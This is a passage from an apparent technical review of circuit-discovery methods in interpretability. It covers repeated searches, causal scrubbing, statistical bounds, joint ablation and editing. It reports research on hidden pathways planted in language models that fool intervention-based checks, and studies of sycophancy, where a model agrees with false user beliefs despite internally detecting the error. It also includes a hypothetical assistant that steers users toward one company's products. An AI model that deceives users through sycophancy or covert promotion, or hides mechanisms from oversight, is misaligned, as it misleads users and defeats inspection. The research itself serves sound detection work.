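The universal core's accuracy was 0.12–0.62 at edge level and 0.51–0.99 at source level. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where the core had seemed nearly complete only because of edges outside it.

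A source-level test also gives the same score to two circuits that select different edges from the same components, because it runs the same edges for both. A researcher could mistake the equal scores for evidence that the two sets of edges are interchangeable.

### One mechanism or several with equal accuracy

The paper compares the interchangeable circuits to degeneracy in biology, which suggests that the model has several ways to do the task. But it calls the edges specific to one band byproducts of extraction, which also fits a model with one mechanism and many optional edges. The paper acknowledges that its evidence directly supports unstable extraction and non-unique circuits, and that only ablating several circuits together could specifically support degeneracy in the model.

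Its positive control does not settle this either. The researchers trained small transformers on two known rules, and a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which one applied. One rule was to copy the token that had followed the query token earlier in the prompt. The other was to give the answer from a table memorised during training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads broke only copying, while ablating the later MLPs broke only the memorised rule.

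In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the tests clearly detected the two mechanisms, but these mechanisms handled different prompts. Two duplicate mechanisms that handle the same prompts would transfer perfectly, and these tests would not distinguish them from a single mechanism.

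The universal core gives somewhat better evidence for one mechanism, because the heads that perform the standard copying procedure, such as induction heads, were concentrated there. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern belonged to the core. The edges specific to one band came disproportionately from heads that mostly attended to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

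The 99% recovery does not count against a model with two complete routes. If each of the five circuits contained one of those routes, at least three would contain the same one. The edges shared by most circuits would then include that complete route and work well. The result does count against a model with many routes that the search picks from at random.

The failure of the strict universal core also does not show that there are several routes, because a single mechanism made of many small contributions can produce a weak universal core and a strong majority core. Suppose one mechanism has 100 edges that each supply 1% of a signal, and each of five runs misses 10 edges at random. Every circuit keeps 90% of the signal. On average, the edges common to all five circuits supply only 59% of the signal, while those in at least three supply 99%.

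Removing whole circuits is more informative. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, but a fully separate duplicate should have kept the model working. Such a duplicate is therefore unlikely in the copying task. The result does not rule out alternative routes that share some essential edges with the circuit, such as those that bring in the input, because removing the circuit would cut those edges too.

The same reasoning applies to the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Its search method penalises edges that an earlier circuit uses. For the name task in GPT-2 small, it found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The paper concludes that the model contains several mechanisms active in normal operation.

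But removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit could do the task alone, but it did not keep the model working without the first. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model may interfere when the first circuit is removed.

In another experiment in the paper, the search was designed to avoid repeating edges across circuits. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of the 20 circuits, only 11 appeared in all of them, yet those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. The circuits therefore shared a small working core despite their low overlap.

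The best three-edge circuit in that core scored 86.7%. Removing any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three edges form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, so they are not three copies of the same route, even though the drop from removing two looks like evidence of backups.

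When the researchers banned all three edges, the search could not find a circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, it did find circuits that performed well. The researchers take this as evidence that the three-edge core is not essential. But within each order, the answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed using position alone, without detecting which name was repeated.

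A stricter target also made the circuits more similar. With a method called Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two name-task circuits was 0.064 when the search rewarded only the right answer. It rose to 0.340 when the circuits had to match the model's full output distribution. So some of the variety came from a target that many different circuits could meet.

### Circuits that fail on different prompts

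*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would describe a model the same way in the technical documents that the EU AI Act requires. He or she varied seven choices in the analysis of the name task in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, the ablation rule and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

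The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that contributed most. Two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers. Statements that left out size, compared only between circuits of the same size, still differed 27.1% of the time.

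Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Any two agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so the search cannot just be returning different versions of the same mechanism.

The two studies differ in design, which explains much of the conflict.

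| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of variation | Words in the prompts | Settings of the analysis |
| Search | ACDC with one threshold per model | Six search objectives with several ablation rules, success measures and thresholds |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, above 70M | From 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest |
| Overlap | Averages of 0.37–0.79 | Median of 0.04 |

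About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were about as accurate as random guessing between two names. Two circuits that perform at chance will not agree beyond chance, whatever mechanism the model uses, so their lack of agreement is evidence that the analysis accepted poor circuits.

The larger circuits are a better test, and their agreement was also close to chance. If two circuits are each 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, they should agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of prompts. Mahale found agreement of up to 92%. Circuits that share a mechanism can also agree at close to the chance rate if they miss different minor edges, because each then fails on different borderline prompts. Kappa therefore shows that the circuits' errors are nearly unrelated, but it doesn't show that their correct answers come from different mechanisms.

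*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has the same weakness but reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts in models above 70M parameters and treats this as support for equivalence. But the circuits' average accuracies in those models were 88–96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. In both, the accurate circuits mostly succeed on the same prompts, but their failures have little in common.

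Mahale's results still matter for anyone who relies on a single published circuit. Using the same measure of success reduced the disagreement between statements only from 73.2% to 59.4%, and using the same random seed hardly changed it. But the results come from one small model and one task, and they show that analysts can disagree without showing that the model has several mechanisms.

### Different circuits for variants of one task

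Changing a task's wording or structure may alter what the model does in a way that changing word frequency does not. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates, with high overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates and attribute this to redundant algorithms. This is suggestive, but low overlap alone does not establish different algorithms, since structural differences in the copying task had not prevented transfer.

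Rai and colleagues did test transfer between task variants, and in 7 of 136 pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. Four of these pairs came from the name task, with at least one in each of the three models, and three came from the task of recalling which object is in which box. The circuits all contained the same share of the model's edges, so differences in size cannot explain these failures, although they probably could explain the result for rare and common words.

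Overlap between the two circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did. Overlap alone could not distinguish one-way transfer from full transfer.

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the loss exceeded the variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. This accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts, but not for variation between repeated searches. Running several searches for each variant would show whether the failures persist. If they do, the model uses different mechanisms on different inputs, which is not degeneracy.

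Researchers usually choose the variants themselves, so they may fail to separate prompts that the model processes differently. Rai and colleagues' method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, scores the importance of every edge on each prompt, groups prompts with similar important edges, and then runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. When the team mixed prompts from two different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task.

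The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Every name-task prompt and 87–99% of the box prompts were in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants. Circuits from random groups also divided this way to some degree in two of the seven pairs, so a division alone is weak evidence. For the pairs where at least one circuit transferred, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

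## Stronger tests and the order in which to apply them

When repeated searches produce several explanations that pass the same test, a stronger test may reject some of them. Researchers can strengthen a test by changing more of the network in each run, covering more inputs, or comparing the results with cases where the answer is known.

### Swapping several variables from several sources

An ordinary interchange intervention replaces one variable with its value from one source input. Li and colleagues attribute a more general version to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025). The experimenter replaces several variables at once, each with its value from its own source input. In the network that adds x, y and z, the base input could be (1, 2, 3), with x + y taken from (4, 5, 6) and z from (7, 8, 9). The output should be 9 + 9 = 18, whereas the three inputs without intervention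 give 6, 15 and 24.

Swapping several parts at once exposes duplicates that single swaps miss. Suppose three units each copy a bit x, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Swapping one unit never changes the output, so the false claim that none of the units matters passes every single-unit test. The claim fails when the experimenter swaps two units at once.

The sources also need to differ. In the small network from the first section that outputs "x₁ and x₂", each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, so it is false that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. If the experimenter takes both units from one source, the network gives its usual output for that source, and the false claim passes all 16 pairs. The claim fails, as before, when h₁ comes from (1, 1) and h₂ from (0, 1).

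The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables, so researchers usually have to sample them. With eight inputs, there are 64 pairs of base and source for one variable and 8⁴, or 4,096, choices of base and sources for three. These swaps also can't reject an explanation whose alignment map works as a lookup table. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) sets a stricter requirement that each step of the algorithm must match its own part of the network, in addition to the whole giving the right results under intervention. The paper leaves open how often real explanations would meet this requirement.

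*Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows that test results can depend heavily on how many units are swapped. It compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified version agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The drop could mean that the simplified version misrepresents how the units work together, or that mixing two inputs half and half creates activations that neither network normally produces, and the score alone does not show which.

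### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, replaces as many activations in each run as the hypothesis allows. In one of Redwood's examples, the input includes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, unit A checks whether the first number is above 3, unit B checks whether the second is, unit D combines the two answers with OR, and unit C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation may come from any input.

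The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each unit that the hypothesis treats as relevant, it draws a random input that gives the hypothesised variable the same value, then repeats the procedure for the units that feed into that unit. Every other unit gets its activation from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average loss should stay the same.

The procedure resamples all the supposedly irrelevant parts together, so it tests claims of the form "only this part is used". In the copying network, where units a and b both copy x, the claim that only a is used implies that b can be given its value from a random input without changing the output. The claim fails because the output is wrong whenever x is 0 and the random input has x = 1, which is a quarter of the runs. In the variant where b copies x only after a is set to 0, b is always 0 in normal runs,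 so the claim passes. This result is correct for the intact network, but the test does not reveal that b is a backup.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tried the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the paper tested hypotheses for all 24 possible orders. The true order had an average squared error of 0, as did the order with the first two digits swapped. The other orders had larger errors, and random labels gave 68.2.

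The same post describes two kinds of false or incomplete hypothesis that causal scrubbing accepts, one of which describes the network too coarsely. If a single box in the hypothesis stands for "sorts the list", causal scrubbing cannot show which sorting algorithm the network uses. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replies that it can tell quicksort from mergesort if the hypothesis splits the procedure into several steps. Both points are correct, so a pass counts for more when the hypothesis is more detailed. The hypothesis that the whole network computes the whole answer passes automatically.

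Causal scrubbing can also miss a false hypothesis when increases and decreases in error cancel out. Suppose a network adds a list of numbers but its answer is always 2 too high, and the last number in the list is either 1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error falls from 2 to 0 in a quarter of runs, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing the errors input by input would reveal the problem, which is more likely in networks that do a task badly.

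### Comparing circuits with random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. For independence, the model's scores after the circuit is removed should be unrelated to its normal scores. For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

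They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuits were known for those two.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
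| Name task, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year completion, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 20% of the edges in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed with little effect. Even so, both circuits matched the full model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their success was not due to chance.

Independence is the most relevant of the three tests for degeneracy. If the model has a second complete mechanism outside the circuit, its scores with the circuit removed should still depend on its normal scores, and the circuit should fail the test. But a circuit also fails if it leaves out part of a single mechanism. A pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test assumes independence until the data contradict it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it misses a real dependence.

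They also found that the damage from removing a circuit can be misleading. On the name and year tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered prompt. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. All of these tests concern where a computation happens, so two accounts of what one circuit computes would get identical results.

### Finding the inputs where an explanation fails

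An intermediate IIA may mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues connect two inputs if swaps between them match the explanation in both directions. They then look for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

Their logic network, which computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, shows how this can reveal a missing variable. Each variable depends on whether two input symbols match, and the model, GPT-2 small, got 99.7% of cases right. The researchers deliberately started with a poor explanation whose only variable was the final answer. Distributed alignment search found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold this variable, with an IIA of about 0.78.

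The inputs fell into two groups, one where (o₁ AND o₂) was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps usually worked within a group and often failed between groups, as we would expect if the place in layer 7 held only o₃. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time, (o₁ AND o₂) differs between base and source in 3/8 of pairs, and swaps fail in half of those pairs and in no others. The expected IIA is therefore 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the observed value.

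Li and colleagues therefore added (o₁ AND o₂) as a variable and found a near-perfect location for it later in the same layer. Another location, in layer 5, had an intermediate score for this variable, and sorting the inputs again separated out o₁. They conclude that the model uses the intended formula and not (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). The near-perfect location for (o₁ AND o₂) supports this, but they report searching only for the intended formula's variables, so they did not test the rival formula as thoroughly.

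A high score within a group can also be weak evidence. When (o₁ AND o₂) is true, the answer is always "true", so swapping an inert component would also pass. Only the other group tests what the location holds. The same problem affects their study of how Llama-3.1-8B recalls the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within English-speaking cities, where every swap should leave the answer as "English".

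A third case avoids this problem. Gemma-2-2B was given ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. The explanation was that the model looks up the answer by the sentence's position. This worked well for the first three positions and the last one but poorly for the six in between. On the inputs where the explanation worked, swaps do change the answer. A classifier using the model's internal features could also predict which new inputs belonged to this group, and on those inputs the IIA was 98%.

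If two rival explanations succeed on different groups of inputs, the network may use a different mechanism for each group. If one explanation succeeds only where it makes the same predictions as the other, it is probably false.

### Error bars and repeated searches

Researchers often check a score while an experiment runs and stop once it looks convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses anytime-valid bounds, which hold at every moment of the experiment with a total error probability of δ. The simplest version puts the true score within

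$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

of the average after n tests. With δ = 0.05 and 5,000 tests, this is ±0.046. A researcher who had fixed the number of tests in advance could use the same kind of bound with δ in place of δₙ and would get ±0.019.

A tighter version tests each possible value of the true score by betting against it. If the value is correct, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so the experimenter rules out any value whose bet reaches that level. For the digit classifier with 10% of units swapped, this method needed 64 tests to certify agreement above 90%, while the simple bound needed 1,141. The bounds also allow an experimenter to run more of the tests that are likely to fail, provided each result is reweighted to match the original mix of tests.

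Such bounds reject explanations that passed by sampling luck, but they do not help choose among explanations that really score well. On the name task, the paper certified five circuits with 3 to 13 heads, each of which restored on average at least 95% of the normal gap between the names. A researcher would know each circuit's score precisely and still not know which one describes the mechanism.

*Certified Circuits* addresses variation in the search itself. It repeats the search many times, deleting each example from the dataset with probability p, and keeps a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. The decision is then guaranteed to survive any r changes to the dataset, where

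$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

With the image settings of p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuit used 13% of the edges instead of 30% and still got every prompt right.

This removes a lot of search noise, but it could also hide degeneracy. If a model has two interchangeable routes and the search returns each in half of the runs, neither reaches 95%, and the certified circuit leaves out both. If the search always picks the same route, the circuit contains only that one and the other looks irrelevant. A researcher interested in degeneracy should therefore examine the components that the method leaves undecided.

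### Networks with a known answer

Positive controls show whether a test can recognise a true explanation. Shi and colleagues used the two Tracr programs for this, although compiled weights look quite different from trained ones. InterpBench's semi-synthetic models also have known circuits, but their weights are more realistic. A procedure for counting mechanisms also needs to be tested on some networks with one planted route and some with two, to check that it reports the right number for each.

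Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added units stay inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before, but become active when an intervention pushes later activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen could tell exactly which of an intervention's successes depended on the pathways by switching them off and repeating it.

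One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When distributed alignment search was trained on models with the more easily detected kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes came mostly from those pathways, even though the models also had their own way of choosing the pronoun. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7%.

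### Activations that the network never produces

The main objection to stronger interventions, illustrated by the planted pathways, is that they may reveal what a network does in states it never otherwise enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even simple swaps can create such states. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, shift activations away from natural ones.

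One of their examples has four inputs and three hidden units, and the network answers "A" if any hidden unit is active. The third unit outputs the sum of the first two inputs minus the sum of the last two, or zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural input of both classes. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0). The third unit then receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and it alone makes the network answer "A". On the other class B activation, the same change produces "A" through the first unit, which some class A inputs also activate.

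Grant and colleagues do not conclude that all such shifts are harmful. A change in a direction that later layers ignore has no effect on the output. The harm also depends on what the researcher is claiming. An intervention that works through an unnatural route may be acceptable for showing that a direction can control the output, but not as evidence of how the network normally works.

They partly address this by keeping interventions close to natural activations. While training the alignment map, they add a penalty for the distance between the swapped activation and the average natural activation with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift without reducing IIA. They point out that a hidden pathway could still be active even with a smaller shift.

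Liu and Chen's results support that caution. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through planted pathways usually stayed closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Their alternative to measuring distance is to repeat each intervention while holding later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs that give the same answer, and to measure how much of the effect disappears. For the more easily detected pathways, this test ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time. It was much less reliable when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. A more elaborate version helped in some models but did no better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

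Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception came when they barred alignment search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, after which 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement showed such dependence. These results suggest that standard interventions on these tasks rarely rely on the kind of hidden pathway that is easier to detect. They are weak evidence about unusual combinations, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of those in the models where Liu and Chen had planted them.

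The objection applies to joint ablation too. Removing two circuits changes more of the network than removing one, so the behaviour may fail because of general damage rather than the loss of both mechanisms. To check this, the experimenter can remove one circuit together with a random set of components as large as the other circuit.

### An order for the tests

The tests work best in an order where each result helps to interpret the next.

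The researcher first repeats the search with new data samples, seeds and settings. If the explanations differ because of search noise, minor components should appear and disappear more or less independently across runs, while a working core remains. If the model has two complete routes and the search keeps only one, whole groups of components should replace each other. A weak test can also make the search alternate between a true and a false circuit, so this step produces candidates but doesn't show which are real. The researcher should then settle on the candidates, the passing threshold and the exact claims before running further tests.

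Controls come next. The negative controls should include false explanations that closely resemble the real candidates, such as the nonsensical carry amounts, and a model with random weights. Many of these will pass if the test is weak. The positive controls should include planted duplicates, because a test that can't find both of two known routes can't be used to count routes when their number is unknown.

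The researcher then tests a wider range of inputs and interventions, focusing on cases where the candidate explanations predict different results. Depending on the claim, the researcher may swap several variables from different sources, use causal scrubbing, or apply another ablation rule. Each real mechanism should remain sufficient under these tests, while false candidates should start to fail. Sorting the inputs into groups can show whether a candidate fails generally or only on one group.

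The next step is joint ablation, which applies to surviving candidates that occupy different parts of the network. If the mechanisms are degenerate, only removing both should break the behaviour, whereas if one candidate is false, removing the true one is enough. When two candidates describe the same components, the choice between them has to rest on the previous step.

The last step tests the explanations on inputs that were not used in the search, to train any alignment map or to choose thresholds. The names in these inputs should be new, as well as the sentences. True claims should hold on new inputs of the same kind, though degenerate parts may behave differently from each other on other kinds.

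### An invented example

Suppose a language model completes lists of weekdays, such as "Monday, Tuesday,", with 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 14%. A search finds two circuits, P and Q, of 40 edges each. They share ten edges near the input and output. On one prompt template, with everything outside the tested circuit mean-ablated, P gets 94% right and Q gets 93%. These figures and those in the table are invented.

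| Step | If both circuits are real | If only P is real |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search 100 times | P in 52 runs, Q in 45, never both | P in 52 runs, Q in 45, never both |
| Negative control: Q with ten edges exchanged for others | 38% | 91% |
| Positive control: 20 networks with one or two planted routes | Right number in 18 | Right number in 11 |
| More templates and resample ablation | P 93%, Q 91% | P 93%, Q 31% |
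| Remove P's own 30 edges | 95% | 16% |
| Remove Q's own 30 edges | 96% | 98% |
| Remove both sets | 15% | 16% |
| Remove P's own edges and 30 random ones | 94% | 16% |
| New lists of consecutive days | P 92%, Q 91% | P 92%, Q 29% |
| New lists that skip a day each time | P 90%, Q 35% | P 90%, Q 14% |

The first row is the same in both cases. If P's and Q's edges appeared independently, they would appear together in about 23 runs, so simple search noise is unlikely to explain the alternation. But the alternation does not show whether Q is real.

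In the right-hand column, the control results show that the test is weak. A circuit with a quarter of its edges swapped still scores 91%, and the count of planted routes is barely more accurate than guessing between one and two. The researcher should change the test and rerun the controls before trusting it. With more templates and resample ablation, Q's score falls to 31%, and removing P's edges then breaks the behaviour even though all of Q remains.

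In the left-hand column, the model still works when either set of edges is removed alone, but fails when both are removed. Removing P's edges along with 30 random ones does little harm, so general damage probably does not explain the failure. The sample must also be large enough, since confirming that a true accuracy of 95% exceeds a 90% pass mark takes at least about 180 prompts on average.

A continuous score can show whether both routes are normally active. Suppose the right day leads the highest-scoring wrong day by 6.0 points in the intact model, by 3.1 without P's edges, by 2.9 without Q's, and by 0 with both sets removed. The two routes' contributions add up to the full 6.0, and either route alone is enough to give the right answer. If Q were only a dormant backup, removing it alone would leave the lead at 6.0.

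For ordinary lists, the researcher can claim that either route keeps accuracy above 90% when the other's own edges are resampled. Only P is enough for lists that skip a day, so P and Q are not copies of each other. Accuracy falls to about chance when both sets of edges are resampled, so a third complete route that needs neither set is unlikely, though other routes could share edges with P or Q.

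## What to do under each reading

Two researchers may see the same scores for the weekday circuits P and Q, 94% and 93%, and still need to take different next steps. A researcher who has shown that both circuits work gains nothing by testing until one of them fails, but a researcher who has only failed to reject Q should keep testing.

| Diagnosis | What to report | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
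| Degeneracy | Every mechanism found, and how they combine | Intervene on them together, or train a network with less duplication |
| Weak test | Candidates that no test has rejected yet | Add interventions and inputs, restrict the alignment map, withhold the claim |
| Search noise | Components that recur across runs | Repeat the search and aggregate |

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Under degeneracy, a list of working circuits is incomplete without an account of how the mechanisms interact. They may add up, take over from each other or handle different inputs, and each arrangement predicts a different result when someone removes one of them. Conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter more once the name movers are gone, can supply part of this account. When Gong and colleagues added the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit for the name task, their measure of incompleteness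 fell from 0.47 to 0.24. In eight other models from six architecture families, additions chosen this way did better than random additions of the same size. But like other searches for backups, the method needs a known mechanism to start from.

If the test was weak, the surviving explanations are guesses that nobody has rejected, and researchers should not present any of them as how the network works. Mahale proposes a rule for withholding such claims from regulatory filings. The analyst lists every combination of settings that a competent person could defend, turns each resulting circuit into a statement by a fixed procedure, and files the most common statement only if its share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated disagreement. On the name task that share was 41%, below the 80% required under even the loosest tolerance Mahale considered.

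This rule catches unstable claims but misses stable false ones. If every defensible analysis of the logic network paired only inputs with the same o₃, all of them would support the false claim that the unit holds (o₁ OR o₃). The rule would also block two true claims if a network had two real mechanisms and the analyses split evenly between them. The analyst could then report the combined claim that either mechanism is enough, if joint ablation supports it.

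Repeating a search and keeping the components that most runs agree on helps only if the runs differ because of noise. In Mahale's study, most of the differences had other causes, so voting across random seeds would have achieved little. The ablation rule and the choice of corrupted prompts jointly accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, and the measure of success for less than 1%, yet the measure of success had the largest effect on the statements. An analyst who standardised only the settings that most changed the circuits would therefore have left the measure of success free to vary.

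### Removing an unwanted behaviour

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one company's products in 80% of conversations, although users have not asked about that company. A team has found a circuit, P, for this behaviour and is unsure about a second circuit, Q.

| | After removing P | After removing P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both are real, and either is enough | 78% | 1% |
| Only P is real | 1% | 1%, and the assistant gets worse at comparing prices |

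If both circuits are real and the team removes only P, the behaviour survives. The team will notice this at 78%, but may not if Q works only on inputs missing from the test set, such as conversations in another language. The team would then release a model it wrongly believes is fixed.

If only P is real and the team removes both, the behaviour disappears, which seems to confirm that both were real. But the team has spent effort on Q, damaged whatever Q's components were doing, and recorded the removal of a mechanism that never existed. Removing P alone first would have exposed the mistake. Q could also suppress P, as Ahmad and colleagues argue most apparent backups do to the mechanism they seem to back up. Removing Q would then strengthen the behaviour if any of P remained.

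The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. If a surviving behaviour would do harm L and removing Q would do harm c, removing Q is worthwhile once the probability that Q is a real second mechanism exceeds c/L. If L is 50 times c, any probability above 2% is enough. The team could reasonably remove Q on such weak evidence, but it should record this as a precaution rather than as the removal of a second mechanism.

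If the circuits differ because of search noise, relying on one of them is a smaller mistake. A team that removes the circuit found in a single run will delete some borderline edges that mostly serve other tasks and miss some that contribute to the behaviour.

Removals in real models often eliminate only part of the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from every layer of an 80-layer language model to suppress an unwanted kind of response. The number of such responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most answers. The direction clearly affects the behaviour, but the remaining cases could come from a second mechanism or from a remnant of the first that the estimated direction missed. Fitting a new direction to those cases, then removing each direction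 alone and both together, would help distinguish these explanations.

Another check is to remove the circuit and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and found almost no working circuit in what remained of four models. This makes a compact backup circuit unlikely, but the paper notes that the search could miss one that is spread over many edges or appears only with different data or a different search objective.

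A team can also remove the right components while misunderstanding what they do. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. A small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged an isolated claim and when a user pressed it to agree. Setting these heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed at about 70%. Someone who deleted them to reduce sycophancy, because the paper's subtitle calls them a "Sycophancy-Lying Circuit", would increase it instead.

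In 70-billion-parameter models, mean ablation of the corresponding heads did not show that they were necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, but the selected heads might equally be only some of those that write the signal. Removing the signal's direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, so the direction is a better target than any particular set of heads. This result does not show that different groups of heads can replace each other.

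Pandey also found that Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy tenfold while the heads remained, and concluded that training masks the circuit without removing it. But these heads help the model resist pressure, and removing the direction had a larger effect after the update, so the newer model may instead make better use of the signal.

### Does knowing the location help?

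The first large test in fact editing cast doubt on the idea that finding a mechanism's location helps when the remedy is to remove it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer recalls the fact, then restores activations from a normal run to see which layers bring the answer back. The paper then edited facts at different layers with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one layer's weights.

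The layer where tracing located a fact hardly predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing predicted success better when the edit was designed to restore the correct answer on a noisy prompt, but even then the choice of layer mattered more.

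ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so a successful edit is a weak test of where a fact is stored. The model might store copies of the fact in many layers, or an edit at one layer might override a single copy stored in another.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed much of this ambiguity by choosing where the model would learn the facts to be unlearned. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on facts about fictitious authors. When training on the facts that would later be unlearned, they updated only a random 10% of the vectors in which MLPs are thought to store knowledge. They then applied four unlearning methods either to that 10% or to a different random 10%. Across 16 comparisons, targeting the correct 10%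 did not reliably improve the trade-off between forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the rest.

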